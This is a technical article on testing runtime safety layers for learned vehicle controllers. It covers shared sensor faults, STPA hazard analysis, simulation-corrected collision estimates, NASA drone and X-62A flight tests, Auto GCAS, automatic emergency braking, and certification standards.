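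Testers should include collisions that the safety layer had no chance of preventing in the results, because the car's owner has to pay for the damage either way. They should list these collisions separately.

No monitor with a finite horizon can rule out these situations completely. Musau and colleagues write that avoiding them requires accounting for the vehicle's own dynamics, predicting how the surroundings will change, and doing both over an infinite time. Their monitor does the first two for only the next second, and even in that time, an opponent's sudden swerve violates its assumption about how opponents move.

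### Sensors that both controllers share

Failures are hardest to find in the vehicle's own log when nothing appears to go wrong. The learned controller drives towards an obstacle, the monitor rates every command safe, and no switch occurs. This happens when the controller and monitor rely on the same faulty sensor, as in the dim corridor where He and colleagues' robot dog failed to detect an object.

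The Vanderbilt car has a similar weakness. Three of the four learned controllers in its physical trial steer by laser scanner, and so does the fallback controller. If the scanner missed a glass door, the learned controller and the fallback would both steer on the same wrong data. The fourth learned controller, a vision network, uses a camera and might detect the door, but the monitor could then hand control to the fallback, which can't detect it.

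A fault shared by the learned controller and the monitor can make them fail together much more often. If each misses 1 in 100 obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's errors come from a shared sensor and the rest are independent, both miss it about once in 900. Improving the software of either one barely lowers that rate, because the sensor causes most of the joint failures.

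*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that splitting a system into a learned controller, a fallback controller and a monitor does not make them independent. A safety case also has to cover the power supplies, processors, memory and communication links they share. For example, a weak battery may slow the computer and weaken the brakes at the same time.

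Testers can look for faults shared by the controller and the monitor by covering part of the scanner, dimming the lights or putting a mirror on the track while an outside camera records the run. The most direct repair is to give the monitor its own sensor. This can be as simple as a bumper switch or a short-range distance sensor, but it has to detect the obstacle early enough for the car to stop.

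### Finding faults before the trial

Testers can find many of these faults on paper before the vehicle moves. A common method is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. It treats accidents as failures of control, so it also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the four steps in the method's handbook:

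1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands and the feedback.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. It may be missing when necessary, harmful when given, too early, too late or out of order, or it may last too long or stop too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The team then turns the causes into safety requirements, which *RL-STPA* (2026) counts as a fifth step. That paper argues that the method fits engineered components well but must be reinterpreted for trained neural networks. This is less of a problem for a conventional safety layer, because its monitor and fallback controller are engineered.

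*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one, while a safety filter keeps the trailing aircraft at a distance and inside the permitted airspace. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time, and a separate monitor hands control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds its speed, angle or load limits.

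Their tables contain most of the faults discussed above. The first two columns below give some of the faults and requirements, and the last adds a matching test for a small car, where an emergency stop can take the place of the pilot:

| Possible fault | Requirement for the aircraft | Test on a small car |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's computation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot | Load the processor with other tasks and measure when the brakes bite |
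| The components' clocks drift apart | Use a common clock | Shift one clock by 50 ms |
| The state estimate is wrong | Check inputs against recent history and physical limits | Shift the estimated position by 0.3 m, once suddenly and once gradually |
| The filter's commands don't arrive | Alert the pilot and switch to the pilot's commands | Block the messages for half a second in a bend |
| The filter finds no safe command | Alert the pilot | Start the car too close to a foam wall to stop |
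| Someone switches the filter back on when the aircraft is already outside its limits | Warn the person first | Switch the layer off, cross the limit and switch it on again |
| The recorder misses data | Check that there is time to record, and alert the crew if recording fails | Run at full load and count the missing entries |

The first test targets the kind of delay that crashed Desai and colleagues' drone. The third test needs both a sudden jump and a slow drift because a check against recent history may catch the jump but accept the drift.

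Hobbs and colleagues sensibly include the recorder in their analysis, treating lost data as a hazard because the crew may have to repeat the flight, with all its risks. They require a record of the inputs and outputs of both the network and the filter, and of whether the filter was active. Recording takes computing time, so the timing tests should run with the recorder switched on.

The analysis also changed the planned procedure. While working through the commands, the team realised that the system must check the aircraft's starting position, because even a perfect filter may be unable to keep the aircraft safe if it starts too close to the boundary or to the other aircraft. The plan also includes flights with a scripted controller in place of the network, so that testers can deliberately create situations in which the filter must act.

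STPA doesn't provide failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to later design work. A team would need 29 correct responses per fault in the table, or 203 in total, to show with 95% confidence that the car responds wrongly to each fault less than 10% of the time.

The method also depends on what the analysts think to ask. The tables for the filter's commands cover missing, harmful and late commands, but not commands that stop too soon. For a switching layer, an entry for those would include returning control too early, which would lead to a test of the dwell time. Because Have Leash was hypothetical, there are no flight logs to compare with the analysis. A team that does the analysis and also flies its vehicle could count how many of the faults in its logs were already in its tables, to measure directly how well the method works.

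## From simulation and the laboratory to vehicles in service

A team that can afford 100 physical runs can usually afford 100,000 simulated ones, so most of the test driving for a real product is simulated. But vehicles tend to perform better in simulation than in reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written robot programs attempted eight tasks ten times each. They succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones, so the failure rate more than doubled, from 10% to 22.5%.

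*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller bias in the same direction. Its simulated scores still correlated strongly with the real ones, which is good enough for choosing the better of two networks. Stating a collision rate is harder because the team has to know how far off the simulator is, and the error can be large. One of the networks on Vanderbilt's racing car kept control for 99% of the time in simulation but less than a quarter of the time on the physical track.

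### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Suppose a team drives its car from 100 random starts and repeats each run in the simulator. The real car collides in 8 runs and the simulated car in 5. The team then simulates 2,000 more random starts, and the simulated car collides in 6% of them. In the paired runs, the simulator understated the collision rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%.

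Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. With $n$ pairs and $N$ extra simulations, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the physical car collides and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ is the same for the simulated car. The second term removes the simulator's bias, whatever its size.

Adding simulated runs to the physical ones reduces the margin of error. If both cars collided in 4 of the 100 pairs, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the 100 physical runs alone. Without the simulator, the team would need about 142 physical runs for the same precision.

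Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, obtained a similar saving with a robot arm that picks up objects. Their method, SureSim, combined 60 evaluations run both on the robot and in simulation with 700 extra simulations. This reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16 and saved about a quarter of the physical evaluations. The robot still had to make 300 attempts, because each of the 60 evaluations was an average over five. In another experiment, the real and simulated scores were almost uncorrelated, and SureSim did no better than physical tests alone.

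Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for how much a simulator can help. With the best weighting of the simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real results and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated ones. On one driving measure, 138 paired runs were as good as 807 real runs alone, which takes a correlation of at least 0.91.

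Collisions are unlikely to correlate that well. If the real and simulated cars each collide in 1% of runs, and half of those collisions occur from the same starting conditions in both, $\rho$ is about 0.5. Even unlimited simulation would then reduce the number of physical runs needed by only a quarter. Luo and colleagues say that rare, severe outcomes and known failure modes need separate testing.

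The real collision rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the share of paired runs in which only the real car collides. If this happens in none of 100 pairs, the rule of three still allows that share to be as high as 3%. Even a million extra simulations can't lower that limit, because they contain no information about hazards the simulator leaves out.

This assumes that the physical runs are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the vehicle. SureSim draws the whole set of conditions first and then chooses at random which ones to test physically. If a team does all its physical runs in the corridor outside its office, the correction applies only there. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the gap between simulator and hardware differed between environments, so a correction from one floor may be wrong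 on another. Even Badithela and colleagues met the assumption only approximately. Their robot handled about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used digital objects from another collection.

Runs that testers choose to find failures don't meet the condition either. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses simulation and a few real tests to choose the next scenario, with the aim of exposing as many real failures as possible. This finds faults efficiently, but the share of failures among the chosen scenarios will be much higher than in ordinary use.

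### Bounding the gap

A team can also measure how much worse the real car can perform than its simulation, and require that much extra margin. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) does this by widening the simulator's model to cover the measured gap and testing the controller against it. Controllers that passed also worked on the hardware, which included a four-legged robot.

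After $N$ random runs, the team can say with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future runs will have a larger error than the largest so far. Suppose that in 59 paired stops, the real car stops at most 0.12 m past the simulated one. The team can then be 95% confident that in at least 95% of future stops, the real car will stop no more than 0.12 m past the simulated one, so it requires the simulated car to stop with at least 0.12 m to spare.

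The team needs 2,995 paired stops to get from 5% down to 1 in 1,000. Showing a collision rate that low directly would take the same number of collision-free runs, but each of those tests the whole system and may wreck the car, while a stop on an empty floor is quick and safe.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the best simulator depends on the method, and that for paired runs it is the one whose error varies least. A simulator that always places the car 0.3 m too far from the wall is therefore more useful than one that is right on average but wrong by a different amount each time. This helps small laboratories, since a crude simulator can be very consistent.

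### A collision-avoidance network on a Cessna

Boeing and Collins Aerospace took a neural network from simulation to a full-size aircraft, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which plans a detour around another aircraft as a list of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for a conventional controller to follow.

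In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network kept the aircraft at a safe distance and returned it to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that a 2% failure rate is too high for the network to work without a safety layer. In 2021, the system flew on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in Washington State.

Collins built the safety layer. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a conventional backup planner that computes a second detour alongside the network's. The monitor predicts where the other aircraft will go and where each detour would take the Cessna, checks whether the two aircraft would stay well clear of each other, and selects a plan. Because the monitor checks a whole plan before the aircraft flies it, it has far more time than a monitor that checks steering commands 20 times a second.

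The tests used a second real aircraft as the intruder and covered several encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and a network that the team had deliberately made defective. At a failure rate of 2%, the sound network would have needed about 1,450 encounters to produce 29 demands. Many of those demands would have been useless, because most of the network's simulated failures began with the other aircraft already so close that the conflict was probably inevitable. Cofer's presentation doesn't report how many encounters the team flew or how often the monitor switched to the backup plan, so it demonstrates that the design works on an aircraft but gives no failure rate.

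In analysis on the ground, a program that checks properties of neural networks confirmed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that the network could fail to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The oncoming case is a good test of the safety layer because the weakness is in the finished network and was not added artificially.

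### NASA's drones and their independent monitors

The best published log of interventions comes from NASA's flights, although the safety layer there guarded a commercial autopilot rather than a learned controller. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 flights, most of them with an eight-rotor drone. The drone's onboard monitors checked for nearby buildings, crowds below, a weak battery, poor satellite reception and other hazards.

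In the first 61 flights, the monitors were disconnected from the autopilot and only logged what they would have done. In the other 54, they could command the drone to hover, fly to a landing site or land immediately. The buildings and crowds existed only in software. A pilot could disconnect the monitors with a radio-controlled relay, and took over after each intervention to fly the drone past the hazard.

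Ancel and colleagues analyse two of the 54 flights in detail. The safety layer responded to hazards ten times, four in one flight and six in the other. Nine responses were to virtual buildings or crowds, and one was to an actual low battery. The second flight also included an unplanned test: as the drone approached a virtual building, its radio link to the ground weakened, and the autopilot's own emergency function intervened before the monitors did.

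All ten responses were what the designers intended, but ten successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The buildings and crowds were virtual, so no sensor had to detect them. Ancel and colleagues say these hazards were good for checking the design but did not fully validate it.

The drone also had no separate fallback controller. Its hover and landing manoeuvres were modes of the same autopilot that the layer was guarding. If the autopilot had failed, the monitor could have detected the failure, but it would have sent its landing command to the failed autopilot. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version needs an independent, highly assured controller.

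The monitor for buildings triggered a hover whenever the drone came within 50 feet (15.2 m) of an obstacle, regardless of its speed. If the drone brakes at 2 m/s² and takes up to 1.5 s to respond, that distance is enough for it to stop from speeds up to about 5.4 m/s, but not from 8 m/s.

### An F-16 flown by AI

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental control software, including AI. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's safety system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft gets too close to one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the AI at any time.

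DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first AI flights, but some differences from the simulations. The programme later flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in mock dogfights, with the two aircraft as close as 2,000 feet (610 m) at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, a collision course would have left about 1.1 seconds to react. A safety pilot is a weak last defence at that range, so safety had to depend mainly on the automatic limits and the rules of the exercise.

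Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the safety layer may still have acted, because a safety trip can disconnect the AI without the pilot touching the switch. Judging the AI would require counts of both safety trips and pilot switch uses.

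*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights in April 2026. The agent used a real infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. A parallel programme tested new rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Neither Ryan nor the Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports how many times a safety system tripped or a pilot took over.

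Even if the safety pilot never intervened, 27 clean intercepts would be consistent with an intervention rate of up to 10.5% per intercept. If the intercepts within a flight were very similar, the eight flights are the better unit, and up to 31% of flights could need an intervention. These are good results for an experimental programme, but the Air Force would need far more flights to show that the AI can do without the safety pilot. By July 2026 it had begun autonomy tests on other modified F-16s (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*), so the number of flights should grow faster from now on.

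### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Some safety layers already protect vehicles in daily service, but they usually override a person rather than a learned controller. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, names the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as the most notable example. It flies on the F-16 and F-35.

Auto GCAS works much like a Simplex monitor. According to Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, it predicts the escape manoeuvres open to the aircraft, compares them with the threat, determines whether it has to act, and takes over if so. On the F-16, the standard escape is to roll upright and pull up hard. The system waits until this manoeuvre would barely clear the terrain, because a fighter pilot who flies low on purpose would otherwise switch it off. Its designers accordingly required it first to do no harm, second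 to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions.

By the early 2020s, public accounts credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten F-16 pilots since 2014. In a typical case, the pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft dives towards the ground. We can tell that the system helped without a control group, because the flight recorder shows the aircraft heading towards fixed terrain and an unconscious pilot would not have pulled up. Such a save is therefore much better evidence of benefit than the 109 interventions on Desai and colleagues' simulated drone, some of which may have been unnecessary.

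A list of saves is still not enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of crashes that happened despite the system being active. Ten saves with no failures would only show that the failure rate on demand is below 26%. Calculating the rate of needless activations would require the flight hours and a judgement of whether each activation was needed, including those that only annoyed a pilot.

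### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking has prevented far more crashes, but it is hard to identify which ones. If a car brakes automatically behind a stopped lorry, nobody knows whether the driver would have braked half a second later. Researchers therefore compare crash rates between large groups of cars.

In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars that had a collision warning and automatic braking with cars of the same model that lacked this optional system, adjusting for other influences on crash risk. The equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often. A 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found that the reduction had grown from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

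Using the same models avoids comparing family cars with sports cars, but the buyers still differ. People who pay extra for a safety system may be more careful drivers. One remedy is to use another type of crash as a measure of exposure. If the system can't affect how often a car is hit from behind, the number of such crashes indicates how much each group drives in dense traffic. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

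| | Hit the car ahead | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without the system | 100 | 100 |
| Cars with the system | 50 | 120 |

The ratio of the two crash types falls from 1 to 0.42, which suggests a 58% reduction. But if both groups drove the same distance, the true reduction is 50%. The method exaggerates the benefit here because it uses crashes in which a car is hit from behind as the baseline, and cars with the system had more of them.

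Cicchino did find an increase of this size. Cars with the warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often. The braking system may have caused some of these collisions, but the cause is uncertain because Cicchino also found that cars with only a low-speed braking system were hit from behind 12% less often. Counting both types of crash in the table, the total falls by only 15%, from 200 to 170.

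In the formula $P = d\,f + c$, a 50% reduction means that $f$ is at most about one half. That is worse than the 24% estimated for Desai and colleagues' drone, yet millions of people use the system. A layer can be worth having even when it is far too unreliable to be the only protection.

### From human drivers to learned controllers

Service records are the best evidence that a safety layer can work for years in rain, dirt and heavy traffic, with ageing sensors and brakes. Some of this evidence also applies to learned controllers, because a braking system that stops a car in time from a given speed and distance will do so whether a person or a network is driving.

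The mix of demands on a safety layer is different for a neural network than for a human operator. A distracted driver usually keeps going straight and an unconscious pilot stops steering, and both are fairly easy to predict. A neural network can fail while it is actively steering, perhaps in a situation a person would find simple. A layer that copes with most human errors may therefore miss many of the network's, and one that copes with most of the network's errors may miss many human ones.

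The timing of the intervention should change as well. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². A driver who needs to move over by 2 m and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² can still steer around the vehicle from about 18 m away. If the system brakes at 25 m, it will sometimes interrupt drivers who were about to steer. If it waits until 18 m, it will interrupt almost nobody, but the car will hit the vehicle at nearly 11 m/s.

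Carmakers have good reason to favour the later point, since annoyed customers switch the system off. A layer that guards a neural network doesn't have this problem, so it can brake at 25 m or earlier. It will make more needless interventions, but fewer demands should end in a crash. The 50% reduction may therefore underestimate what the same sensors and brakes could do for a learned controller.

### Failure rates too low to test

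Before a learned controller replaces a human driver, people will want to know that it causes no more deaths per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 how much driving it would take to show this. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

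Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the same argument about aircraft software in 1993. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The table shows how much failure-free operation each claim requires. It uses Kalra and Paddock's car fleet and assumes 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

| Event | Rate to rule out | Clean exposure needed | Time needed |
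|---|---|---|---|
| Reported car crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 26 days |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 65 days |
| Death on the road | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years |

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, a fleet needs to drive more than ten billion miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which would take the hundred cars over 450 years.

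Since 2016, it has become less impractical to collect enough miles to assess the safety of driverless cars. Waymo's driverless taxis alone had covered more than 100 million miles by autumn 2025. But every substantial software update raises the question of whether the earlier miles still count as evidence of safety, and a company can only collect this evidence after it has put the cars on the road.

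### How much of the burden a safety layer removes

Advocates of runtime assurance reply that the learned controller doesn't need such a low failure rate if a small, trusted layer catches its mistakes. The X-62A's developers, for example, made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, while the system of safety trips stayed the same. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that each test carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

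Testing on a track could also take much less time. Suppose a network produces one demand per 10,000 miles and every failure on demand kills somebody. To match the human death rate, the layer may fail on at most about 1 in 9,200 demands. Testers can show this by running 27,500 demands without a failure. At two minutes each, that would take 38 days of continuous testing on one track, whereas the hundred cars would have to drive for 12.5 years.

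For the aircraft target, the saving is larger but the testing is less practical. If the network produces one demand per 1,000 hours, the layer must fail on no more than one demand in a million. The three million clean demands needed to show this would take more than 11 years of continuous testing on one aircraft.

However, provoking demands doesn't measure how often the layer itself causes collisions. Showing in ordinary driving that such collisions are as rare as human-caused deaths would again require the full 275 million miles. This part of the claim has to rest on analysis, for example a proof that the fallback controller never brakes harder than the car behind can manage. Such a proof would need assumptions about the car behind that are hard to verify on a public road.

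Faults that affect both the network and the monitor also limit how reliable the layer can be. If a sensor fault misleads both in one of every 1,000 demands, the layer's failure rate can't be lower than 0.1%, about nine times the limit in the car example. Such faults are also hard to rule out by testing. Butler and Finelli argued that showing that two components fail independently takes as much testing as directly showing that the pair has a tiny failure probability.

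It is also doubtful whether the trusted part is always small. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. His example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a taxiway. To detect the network's errors, the monitors have to estimate the aircraft's position themselves, which is most of what the network does.

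To solve this, Collins used several conventional monitors, based on satellite navigation, image processing and inertial sensors, and relied on whichever gave the most certain estimate. When the monitors detected a problem, they could slow the aircraft before stopping it. This gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and avoided some needless stops on the runway. The need for these interventions came from badly trained networks, such as one that had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The design is sensible, and using different sensors directly addresses shared failures, but the safety layer is no longer simple enough for one person to check in an afternoon.

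Finally, the layer protects only against the hazards on its list. Auto GCAS prevents crashes into the ground, but it would not stop a network from flying into a storm. Longer lists help, as the X-62A's 200 limits show, but each new entry needs its own sensor data and tests, and a rule for resolving conflicts with other entries. On NASA's drone, for example, an order to land took priority over an order to hover.

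### What the standard asks for and what regulators accept

The main technical standard for these designs is ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended to other aircraft in 2021. It concerns aircraft with "complex functions", meaning software, such as a neural network, that engineers can't assure by the usual methods. In the standard's design, trusted parts check the function's inputs, monitor the aircraft's behaviour, switch control when necessary and carry out a recovery. These parts have to meet the assurance requirements that the complex function can't.

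According to Cofer, the commercial purpose of the 2017 version is to let a manufacturer update the complex function without certifying the whole aircraft again, provided the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the monitors and the architecture. This would put the X-62A's arrangement to commercial use. It saves work only if the old layer can handle the demands that the new network produces, so somebody still has to test each update together with the layer.

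Regulators have been more cautious. Ordinary aviation software rules require evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, but nobody can trace the individual weights of a neural network to requirements. In his 2023 presentation, Cofer expected approval to start with networks of any size for tasks where a failure has only minor consequences, and small networks with a few numerical inputs for critical tasks. He did not yet expect large vision networks to meet the requirements for critical tasks. The supporting methods he listed include runtime assurance, formal analysis and dense testing.

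He and Schumann note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists many assurance objectives for machine learning. To meet these objectives for a vision network that steers a drone down a runway, they combine statistical analysis of the network with a runtime monitor. A manufacturer who follows this approach has to test the network even if the monitor is good.

The United States is still preparing rules for some of the necessary parts. Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) reports that the FAA was finalising its certification standards for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. Companies are building products in anticipation. Shield AI (2025) said it was developing a runtime assurance package to strict software standards and planned to offer it to customers by mid-2026.

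Car regulation is simpler, because the driver is still responsible and the regulator can test the braking system directly. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule requiring new cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. The rule also includes tests for needless braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. These tests are a sensible minimum, but a car can pass both and still brake needlessly once every few thousand miles, which would show up only in its service record.
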